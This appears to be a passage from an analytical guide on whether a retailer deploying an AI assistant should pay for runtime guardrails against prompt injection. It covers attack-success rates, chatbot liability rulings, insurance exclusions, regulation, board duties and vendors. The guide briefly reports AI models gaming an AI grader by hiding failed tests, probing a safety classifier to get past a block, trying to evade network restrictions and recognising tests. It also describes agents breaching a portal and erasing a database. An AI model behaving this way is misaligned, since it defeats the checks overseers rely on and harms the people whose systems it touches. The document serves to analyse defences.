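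Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the set-up may have put its models at a disadvantage. They ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran through their public interfaces, which may include some. The choice of attacks could still favour particular models. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison because it was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks. These details probably don't fully explain a tenfold gap.

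The results don't show how much of the resistance of OpenAI's models comes from training and how much from checks behind the interface, because nobody outside the company can separate the two.

### The product and the developer interface

The 0.5% figure for Opus 4.8 applies to Anthropic's own browser products. According to VentureBeat, the model comes without those safeguards when other companies' software calls it through the API. If the retailer built a browsing agent on Opus 4.8, the relevant figure would be 31.5% until it added its own checks. Anthropic's agent product Claude Cowork always runs with at least the probes.

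Some protections do apply to the API, including the classifiers that screen requests to Fable for dangerous biology or hacking. They wouldn't help the retailer much, since a planted request for ten extra refunds falls into neither category.

The system prompt differs as well, since the retailer writes its own. When Anthropic tested its 5.1 models, the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the models' handling of harmful requests. A retailer that tries a model on the supplier's website and then builds on the API has therefore tested a different system from the one its customers will use.

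The interface doesn't always change the result, though. Anthropic ran its election tests of Opus 5 on claude.ai and through the API with no system prompt. In both settings, the model declined all 300 prohibited requests and responded appropriately in 91% of longer conversations.

Those tests mainly measure whether the model will help someone deceive voters. A model can pass them and still give an honest voter last year's registration deadline. Anyone who found such an error through the API would have to ask the same question on claude.ai before attributing the error to missing safeguards.

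### Could better training replace the checks?

The browser results are the best argument for letting training replace separate checks. In two months, the attack success rate against Anthropic's Opus model without those checks fell from 31.5% to 3.7%, and the rate for Sonnet 5 is already below 1%. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Checks that caught every attack would prevent 315 successes per 1,000 such attacks with Opus 4.8, 37 with Opus 5 and 9 with Sonnet 5, but they would wrongly block as many honest customers as before. As the number of successful attacks left to prevent falls, a check with a 1% false-block rate will at some point do more harm than good.

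This argument is right for some checks, and the retailer should expect to retire a few, but models don't become more resistant to attacks with every release. Attacks succeeded against Mythos Preview in 5.9% of attempts and against the later Mythos 5 in 29.7%, apparently on the same test. Auto mode stopped every attack on Mythos 5. A deployer that removed its checks after testing Mythos Preview would have been badly exposed when it upgraded to Mythos 5.

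Tests of trained behaviour may also mislead if models behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines figures from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, analysis of the model's internal signals linked some choice the model made to its recognition of a test. The share was 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much. The audit wasn't an injection test, so the retailer shouldn't conclude from it that the browser rates are wrong. A refund limit in ordinary code doesn't have this problem, because it works the same way in a test as in use.

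Developers have kept their own checks too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards made its general release possible. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Could the checks make training secondary?

Someone could use the same table to argue the reverse, that a deployer with checks this good could just buy the cheapest model and ignore how well it resists attacks. Without auto mode, nearly a third of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. With it, only one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded against Mythos 5.

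The best counterevidence comes from the tests of computer use, in which the model operates a graphical desktop. The May safeguards reduced the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Given 200 attempts per scenario, attackers broke 7 of 14 scenarios without the safeguards and 8 with them. One lucky attempt explains the extra scenario, but the safeguards didn't stop a persistent attacker. Without safeguards, 0.54% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one scenario, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new model. In the coding test, probes reduced the number of successful attempts against Mythos 5 only from about 36 to 33 in 8,000.

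Checks also work less well on a model that looks for ways around them. While Anthropic's staff were using Opus 4.8 internally, an AI grader kept sending its work back because tests were failing. The grader received only the last 400 kilobytes of the record. Opus 4.8 stopped writing the word "failed" and generated enough passing results to push the failures out of that window. After a classifier wrongly blocked an early version of Opus 5, the model ran the classifier locally and tested parts of its input to find what had triggered the block. Anthropic found attempts by Opus 5 to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. A miss rate measured on outside attackers doesn't include the model's own attempts.

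Sometimes the checks are absent. When Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic was running them without the safeguards of its released models, as is standard in such tests. A misconfiguration had also connected the supposedly closed test environment to the internet. Training was then the main protection left, and it failed in four cases. The retailer would be in a similar position if an outage took down a check and the system let requests through without it.

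A check can make behaviour worse by handing work to another model. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was slightly less aligned on some measures when flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 is less aligned. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of doing harm.

### Switch the checks off one at a time

Training and checks can make up for each other's failures only if they fail on different attacks. Anthropic describes auto mode's two parts as failing independently, because one inspects incoming data and the other inspects outgoing actions. The published totals don't include a run with each part alone, so they can't confirm this.

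The retailer can run that test on its own system. Suppose 30 of its 200 planted notes lead to an improper refund with every check off, and none do with every check on. It then repeats the test with one check missing each time. Without the scanner that looks for planted instructions, 4 notes succeed, and without the gate, 17 do. Those 21 attacks each depended on a single check, while either check would have stopped the other 9. (The model's answers vary, so the retailer should repeat each run several times.)

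If removing a check changes nothing, the check may be a useful backup or it may be useless. The retailer can find out by running it alone. A scanner that stops 13 of the 30 attacks by itself is worth keeping in case the gate goes down, but one that stops none provides no protection against this kind of attack.

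## Establish who bears the loss and why the board is involved

Tests like these estimate how many bad refunds and replies the checks prevent. Whether the retailer should pay for the checks depends partly on who would otherwise bear the loss.

The usual argument for a separate budget is that the retailer can't retrain the model it bought, but courts may still hold it responsible for what its assistant tells customers, and its insurer may refuse to pay. So it buys a control that it owns, can adjust the same evening, and can show to a judge or an insurer. The directors get involved because the loss falls on the company they oversee.

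The first step is true of nearly every company that rents a model, although a company that runs an open model could fine-tune it. The other steps need evidence.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out requests made after travel.

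An employee told Moffatt by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and C$845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't refund the difference. It offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

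Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

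He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, or C$812.02 in total. (The decision contains two slips in addition. By its own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.)

The case is weaker as a precedent than its fame suggests. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada, represented by an employee, relied on contract terms it never filed and gave no information about how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

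Still, the retailer could have a very similar failure. A grounding check that compared the reply with the linked page would have had a good chance of catching the contradiction. One such claim would hardly justify the check, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to many customers. A thousand passengers with Moffatt's claim would have been owed about C$650,000.

### The Hamm ruling

A German court has since gone further. The beauty company Aesthetify had a website chatbot that answered questions and offered appointments. In April 2025 the chatbot told a user that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but don't hold that qualification, and a consumer association sued.

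The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026, in a judgment that the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on the company's own web pages, which contained nothing false about the two men. The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool and that its answers were the company's own conduct.

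The court cited Aesthetify's response to the complaint as evidence that the company controlled the chatbot. Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off, then added an instruction to its prompt to answer questions about specialists neutrally and a filter that removed the German word for specialist from its replies. After these changes, the false answers stopped. The court added that even under a more lenient legal test, Aesthetify should have added these safeguards before launch, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications and the fix was easy.

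This is the best available evidence that a deployer can own a control without owning the model, since nobody had to change any weights. But the filter was crude. Aesthetify's website had also advertised doctors who really were specialists, and a filter on that word would suppress true answers about them too.

Aesthetify has to reimburse €260 of the association's costs. If it culpably repeats the claims, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time. A check that prevents a repeat is therefore worth much more after the ruling than before. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice and left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

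### Whether a check helps in court

The law firm DLA Piper suggests in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) that the two cases may point towards courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots' statements. That fits Hamm better than Moffatt. Under the German rule on misleading advertising, Aesthetify had to stop whether or not it had been careful. In Moffatt, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. An airline with test results and a log of its checks might have had a defence, though it would still have needed to explain why the checks let that answer through.

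The provider's care mattered more in a Chinese case. In June 2025 an AI app gave the wrong address for a campus to a user who had asked about university admissions. The app insisted it was right, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue, which the user did. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim because the provider is liable only if it is at fault, and because the app's promise didn't express the provider's intention. The lawyers Song and Wang add that the provider had used common industry techniques to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors.

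The Hangzhou case gives the retailer little reassurance. A customer who asks the shop's own assistant about its refunds has better grounds for relying on the answer than someone who asks a general-purpose app about a university, since that person isn't buying anything from the university through the app. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* bases this argument on apparent authority, the legal rule that a business may be bound by an agent whom it has led customers to trust. A chatbot with the shop's branding and an official customer-service role could well be such an agent. On this view, the retailer might have to honour a voucher that its assistant invented.

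Several rulings often cited alongside these concern companies that run their own models, so they can't show what a deployer owes when it rents one. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg ruling on a false claim by Grok, the chatbot on X, that an association received government money. In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recounts Google's argument that users could check the summaries themselves. The court found a disclaimer insufficient, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Google will appeal. Still, the ruling suggests that a disclaimer under a shop's chat window may not protect the shop either.

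DLA Piper had found no comparable US decision by June 2026. One US court has let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, but that company develops the model behind its chatbot.

Lawyers now recommend runtime checks more readily than courts require them. In response to the Hamm ruling, Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) advises combining measures such as topic filters, guardrails, human review and spot checks. The court ordered Aesthetify only to stop making the false claims. Another law firm, Härting, points out in *A chatbot gone astray* that a company will probably learn of a violation only from the faulty answer. That is a good reason to check answers before customers see them, but a company could also comply by removing the chatbot.

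### What general liability insurance no longer covers

Most businesses in the United States carry commercial general liability insurance. For years these policies didn't mention AI, so they might cover a loss that involved it. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it with "silent cyber", the unpriced cover for hacking that insurers discovered in their policies about twenty years ago. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and creating a new market in cyber insurance.

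Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms that most general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under a separate form for products and completed work.

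The exclusions define generative AI very broadly. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, quotes the definition as any machine-based learning system or model trained on data that can create "content or responses". The loss only has to arise out of such a system for an exclusion to apply.

For a US shop with the retailer's assistant, the effect of CG 40 47 depends on what goes wrong:

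| Failure | Kind of loss | Ordinary general liability cover | With CG 40 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant calls a dented pressure cooker safe and it burns a customer | Bodily injury | Usually yes | Excluded |
| A reply reveals a neighbour's address | Invasion of privacy | Sometimes, unless a data exclusion applies | Excluded |
| The assistant misstates the refund policy, as Air Canada's chatbot did | A customer's financial loss | Usually no | Little change |
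| The assistant pays an improper refund | The shop's own loss | No | No change |

So the exclusion would have had little effect on a claim like Moffatt's. A company would normally rely on errors-and-omissions insurance for that, which covers mistakes in professional services. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading to that insurance too. In 2025, the insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions and other policies. The exclusion also applies to claims about the insured's own AI policies and procedures, which could include a complaint that a shop had set its checks badly.

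Nobody has a good count of how many businesses these exclusions affect. Rosanes reported in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April 2026. That headline is based on a review of state filings that found 2,369 exclusion records in force in 49 states. A filing lets an insurer use a form but doesn't add it to any policy, and one insurer could account for dozens of records by filing in every state. In July, one of the people who wrote the ISO forms still didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Most insurers' wording still didn't address AI, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers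 against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

Insurers have a reasonable motive, because an AI system can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, and they have few past losses from which to set a price. Lyons gives the example of an inspection system that passes an entire run of defective goods. Insurers also point to rising litigation. A study by the broker Gallagher counted more than ten times as many AI-related lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. But the two largest groups in that study were patent and copyright claims, which a check on a shop's refund promises would not prevent.

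### How an exclusion changes the value of a check

Suppose a loss of *L* has a probability *p* each year without a check and *q* with one, and insurance would pay a share *i* of it. The check saves the company, on average,

(*p* − *q*) × *L* × (1 − *i*)

If the loss is €400,000 and the check cuts its annual probability from 2% to 0.5%, the expected saving is €6,000 a year without insurance, but only €600 with insurance that pays 90% of the loss. A check costing €3,000 a year would therefore be worth buying for the insured company only if an exclusion removed its cover.

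The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, removes cover for any personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, whether or not the company had a guardrail. Insurers could encourage checks more directly by charging less to companies that use them, as some already do for sprinklers and burglar alarms.

That would require insurers to sell the cover. The law firm Fenwick finds that when insurers address AI in their policies, they exclude it more often than include it. In August 2026, Rosanes reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that no admitted product replaced the excluded cover. An admitted product comes from an insurer licensed in the buyer's state, and a state fund usually pays some claims if that insurer fails. Without an admitted product, buyers have to use specialist insurers.

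Armilla, a start-up, sells one of the specialist products, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the policy would pay for losses when an AI tool performed worse than expected, for instance if a chatbot gave correct information 95% of the time at the start and only 85% later. Payment depends more on measured performance than on any list of guardrails. A retailer whose assistant had always been wrong 5% of the time might get nothing for losses from those errors.

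The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company comes closer to asking for runtime controls. It ties its insurance to an audit against a standard called AIUC-1, which includes restrictions on unsafe tool calls. The retailer's refund gate is this kind of control. The company promotes both the standard and the insurance, so its requirements don't yet show what ordinary insurers will demand.

Some brokers oppose blanket exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as Saini reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (2026). Until courts interpret the new wording, a company can't be sure whether a loss "arises out of" AI if it happened because an employee copied one wrong sentence from an AI assistant. The retailer should read the endorsements at its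 next renewal and ask the insurer in writing what evidence of controls would lower the premium.

### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act gives deployers duties on human oversight, monitoring and logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

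These duties were due to apply in August 2026. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including both of those examples, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

An assistant that answers questions and issues refunds isn't on the list, so Article 26 doesn't require the retailer to check anything. That could change if the retailer let the assistant decide which customers may pay in instalments, because this might involve assessing their credit. Even then, the Act sets requirements for human oversight and records but doesn't require a deployer to buy a guardrail. A gate that refers cases to staff would help, but so might a trained employee with a good dashboard and the power to switch the system off.

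A separate rule in Article 50 requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Eckert gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The duty falls on the provider, which may be the retailer if it built the assistant itself. A notice in the chat window satisfies the rule without any check on what the assistant writes. Article 50 also requires deployers to make some disclosures, such as labelling deepfakes and telling people about emotion recognition, but a refund assistant neither produces deepfakes nor recognises emotions.

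California took a different approach with AB 316, enacted in 2025. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper notes that defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. The law doesn't require a control either, but a shop that recorded each proposed refund and each verdict would have more evidence to present than one that kept only the chat.

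FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, offers the clearest case of an official body naming guardrails as a control. Its 2026 oversight report suggests that firms using AI agents consider how to track the agents' actions, where to involve a person, and how to set up guardrails that restrict what the agents do. This guidance creates no new legal duty and applies only to brokerage firms.

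Laws aimed at developers don't fill the gap for deployers. Illinois, for example, now requires the largest frontier developers to adopt safety measures, report incidents and have yearly outside audits (Hunter, 2026, *AI Guardrails Are the New Black*). An audit of the developer might make its model safer, but it can't show whether the retailer's own refund limit works.

### What company law expects of directors

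In the United States, the decision should reach a board of directors mainly because directors have a separate duty of oversight. The courts of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, have developed this duty since a 1996 case called Caremark. Directors breach the duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports the company's main legal risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its warnings.

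In 2015 the ice cream maker Blue Bell sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had food-safety procedures, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no process that required managers to report problems. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead. The court reasoned that because the company made only ice cream, food safety was so central to its business that the directors had to make some effort to oversee it themselves.

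The comparison is uncomfortable for a company whose chatbot gives medical advice, but much weaker for the retailer. A few hundred euros in bad refunds is an ordinary business loss, and a Delaware court declined in 2009 to hold Citigroup's directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk, in a case about the bank's subprime mortgage losses. Leaking customer addresses comes closer because it may break privacy law.

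The board's duty also concerns the process it follows. These cases don't oblige a board to buy a classifier, and a board that bought one without ever asking for its miss rate might be in a worse position than one that received a monthly report on an assistant with fewer checks. A useful report would include how many bad refunds got through, how many honest customers the checks stopped, and any period when a check was down.

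Directors also have a personal stake, because their own insurance may exclude claims over AI. Berkley wrote its absolute AI exclusion for directors' and officers' policies too, which normally help pay when shareholders sue the people who run a company. The lawyer Alana McMullin told Insurance Journal that she expects these policies and errors-and-omissions cover to produce the first court fights over AI exclusions. Directors whose policy contains such an exclusion could have to rely on the company or their own money to defend a claim that they supervised its AI badly.

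### What companies tell their shareholders

Many more boards now sign off on warnings about AI. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in October 2025 that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. Companies have a strong incentive to disclose a risk whether or not they have done anything about it, because shareholders may sue if a company knew about a risk and left it out.

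Companies mention the remedy less often. Hunter searched 90 days of filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found 26 uses of "guardrails" within seven words of "AI" or "artificial intelligence". The search covered the summer, when few companies publish the annual reports that contain their fullest risk sections, so it probably understates the total. Companies also use the word loosely. ICICI Bank's "framework of guardrails" includes restricted areas for AI use, model governance, human oversight and data access controls. An investor couldn't tell from that description whether any software inspects an output before a customer receives it.

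Hunter also reports that much of the work inside companies falls to the chief information officer. That division seems right. The board can decide how large a loss the company will accept and insist on hearing about failures, while the people who run the systems choose the checks. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that boards oversee guardrails than the claim that they "buy guardrails".

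Hunter's article also reports that only 6% of public company directors surveyed said their board had a formal policy on directors' own use of AI, such as having it summarise confidential board papers. That figure does not measure board oversight of the company's AI.

### The Medicare and Binance incidents

People who argue for runtime checks can point to two large incidents from 2026. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

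The deployer's argument fits this case badly. OpenAI controlled both the model and the software around it, so it could have changed either. A gate on the agent's network connections might have blocked access to the portal if the agent's request had gone through the gate. The Australian government controlled neither the model nor the agent, so it could protect the portal only with ordinary access controls. A guardrail on a government chatbot would have made no difference. Better logs might have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, but a person would still have had to tell the Australian government.

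In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the attackers had spent months preparing, which included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Narrow permissions on that tool, or a check the attackers couldn't reach, could have stopped the step that depended on it. Neither would have prevented the interviews, and attackers with months to prepare might have found another route.

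The FBI's statement is about who carried out the attack. The account of how they did it comes from the victim, which has an interest in describing the attack as exceptionally elaborate. Ori Segal, a security executive, gave The Jerusalem Post his informed opinion that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI. None of these accounts would support a vendor in presenting the whole $6.3 billion as the cost of a missing guardrail.

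In 2025, Replit's coding agent erased a user's live database. This case is smaller, but it is better evidence because one specific control, a narrower permission, would have prevented the loss.

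## Judge the products on sale and size the budget

A company that decides to pay for checks has to budget for them, choose a product and estimate its value to the company. Surveys differ widely on how many companies have set aside money.

### How many companies have a separate budget

The venture capital firm Felicis surveyed 45 security leaders in spring 2026. Storm, Bartus and Wang report in *CISOs Have Budget for AI Security* that 78% had a dedicated budget for securing AI. Most of these budgets were between $100,000 and $1 million, and 18% of respondents had between $1 million and $5 million.

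Two larger surveys give much lower figures. The security company Thales (2026) commissioned a survey of more than 3,100 people in 20 countries. In that survey, 30% reported a dedicated AI security budget, up from 20% a year earlier, and 53% still used their existing security budgets. Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers 300 US companies with at least 3,000 employees. Only 1% of them had a dedicated budget in December 2025, and another 21% expected to add one within a year.

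The gap probably exists because people who answer a venture investor's survey buy new products earlier than most. Some of them also have unusually large budgets. The companies in Pentera's survey spend an average of $2.48 million a year on all cybersecurity, so $1 million for AI would take 40% of that. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because even with only 45 answers, a result of 78% is consistent with a true share of about 64% to 87% among similar people.

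The wording of the question also affects the answers. Pentera let respondents say that their AI security money was part of a broader security budget, and 78% did. A head of security who has reserved $300,000 for AI within the security budget could truthfully choose that answer and also tell Felicis that the money is dedicated.

Thales's 30% is probably the best single estimate, though Thales and Pentera both sell security products and benefit when companies seem underprotected. By that estimate, most companies that pay for guardrails use an existing budget.

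Spending plans are growing faster than actual use. The research firm ETR (2026) surveyed 517 security leaders, and 59% planned to spend more on protecting language models and generative AI, the leading area for planned budget growth. Only 3% had broadly deployed controls designed for agents, and 20% had none. In a survey of about 300 security leaders by the consulting firm BCG, fewer than one in five had adopted prompt injection detection.

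The closest evidence for a shop is a late-2025 survey by a security association for retail and hospitality companies. Channel Dive reports that about nine in ten security chiefs expected their AI security budgets to rise. But only 26% expected AI to increase the overall security budget, while 28% expected it to take money from other uses. The retailer should therefore ask what a guardrail would replace, since cutting card-fraud screening to pay for one could easily leave it worse off.

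Guardrail budgets may also be at risk. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey of 750 IT decision-makers for the security company Exabeam. They named AI as the main reason their security budgets were growing and as the first item they would cut. Their answers concern AI spending generally, so guardrail spending could fare better or worse.

### Who controls the money

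Boards discuss AI much more often than they approve spending on it. The *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* from NACD, the US association of company directors, asked what boards had done to oversee AI. Of the 146 respondents, 62% said their boards had set aside time for the full board to discuss it and 49% said they had assessed its risks, but only 8.9% (13 respondents) said they had approved an annual budget for AI projects. That budget could be for any kind of AI project, so even fewer boards have probably approved a guardrail. Only 6% reported setting metrics for management's reports on AI.

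Directors have since become more interested in AI. *NACD Quarterly Survey* (Sikora, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 65% of 132 public company directors expected AI to be among their board's top issues in the next quarter, up from 27% in early 2025. But 90% of the board members in another survey thought that senior executives and the people who report to them should lead AI (Gerut, 2026, *Boards say the C-suite owns AI strategy. The C-suite doesn’t agree*). Executives generally buy the guardrails, although boards ask about them.

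The executive who does so varies by company. In Pentera's survey, 56% of companies shared responsibility for AI security among several teams, and 20% gave it to the security team alone. A report by the vendor Acuvity, covered by Security Magazine, found that chief information officers led AI security in 29% of companies and heads of security in 14.5%. Heyman (2026), in *Cross-Functional AI Risks Are Driving Security Purchase Decisions Well Beyond the CISO*, warns vendors that their sales will stall if they talk only to the head of security.

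Technology chief executives rank AI security and risk lowest among their urgent strategic priorities, according to a March 2026 finding in *AI Vendor Race* (Lee, 2026), a summary of research by the analyst firm Gartner. Lee is addressing companies that sell technology, and advises them to build guardrails so that customers sign sooner. The finding is therefore weak evidence about buyers, although it seems to contradict the growth in spending. It does suggest that suppliers may not provide good checks unless customers ask for them.

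### Analysts' spending forecasts

Gartner (2026) expects companies to spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027:

| Segment | 2026, millions | 2027, millions | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 | $851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | $433 | $749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | $275 | $462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | $251 | $429 | 70.9% |
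| Other | $1,368 | $2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | $2,835 | $4,783 | 68.7% |

None of these rows measures guardrails alone. A runtime check could fall under application security or gateways, while a governance platform may only keep an inventory and record approvals. "Other" makes up 48% of the total. The $4.8 billion figure therefore overstates the market for guardrails, possibly by several times.

Forecasts for governance software differ even more. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, puts 2026 spending on AI governance at $492 million, compared with $275 million for governance platforms in the August table. It predicts that spending will pass $1 billion by 2030, whereas Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* predicts $15.8 billion for that year. The firms must be counting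 different products. Analysts expect growth, but the retailer can't use these figures to decide how much to spend.

### What suppliers sell

Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a buyer's guide from November, covers 46 vendors and product families. Most products a deployer might use as a runtime check fall into four categories.

Cloud companies and model developers bundle filters with their services. These filters take the least work to install because the traffic already passes through the supplier's systems, but the supplier chooses what they detect. The classifiers on Anthropic's Fable models, for example, would not block an invented voucher. A retailer that changes supplier may lose the filter along with the model.

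Open guard models such as Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard have no licence fee, and the retailer can keep one version for as long as it likes. However, somebody has to run the model, write its policy and retest it. If that takes one day a week from an engineer who costs $150,000 a year, the labour costs $30,000 a year, not counting computing.

Independent products work with models from several developers, so a company can keep one set of rules when it changes models. Fiddler, for example, helps developers test an agent before launch, then filters its inputs and outputs once it is in use. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports Fiddler's claim that its filters add less than 80 milliseconds to each request. The drawback, apart from the fee, is that another company may process customers' messages.

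Agent-permission systems control what agents can reach and do. Zenity's product lists a company's agents with their tools and data, and flags agents with more access than they need, such as one that can change a database it only needs to read. Replit's coding agent had this kind of excess access when it erased a live database. According to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026), the software checks every action against the customer's rules, then blocks a forbidden action or shuts down the agent, depending on how serious the breach is.

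This last kind makes the most sense for a company with hundreds of agents that different teams have set up. The retailer has one assistant with two tools, and can build the same limits into its own refund service.

### Acquisitions

Large security companies have been buying the specialists. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Check Point bought Lakera and F5 bought CalypsoAI. In August 2026, Fortinet bought Virtue AI and Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, according to SecurityInfoWatch (*Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security*, 2026; *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026).

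Three of the 2026 deals for companies that secure AI agents have a stated or reported price:

| Month | Buyer | Target | Price | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Cisco | Astrix | $400 million | Felicis |
| November | CrowdStrike | Fiddler and Dreadnode | $495 million together | The Wall Street Journal |
| December | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | F5 and Zenity |

Only the Zenity price comes from the companies themselves. F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to its revenue this fiscal year. If that covers about half a year, F5 is paying roughly 17 times Zenity's annual revenue. F5 also cut its earnings forecast for the year by 4.1% because of the cost of integrating the product. F5 evidently expects demand to grow quickly, but the price doesn't show how many attacks the product stops.

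### Will the market stay separate?

Storm and colleagues argue that it will, at least for controls on agents. Existing security products assume human users and stable software, whereas agents act by themselves with permissions someone has delegated to them. They think established companies can't secure agents by adding a feature to an existing product. They point out that cloud security start-ups faced the same doubts in 2018, and that one start-up, Wiz, proved them wrong. Investors also still back independent companies. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*).

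Companies also have a technical reason to use a separate supplier. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, notes that a product that works through other companies' platforms can enforce rules only as far as each platform allows, and that agents rarely stay on one platform. A cloud company's own filter is limited in the same way once an agent leaves its cloud.

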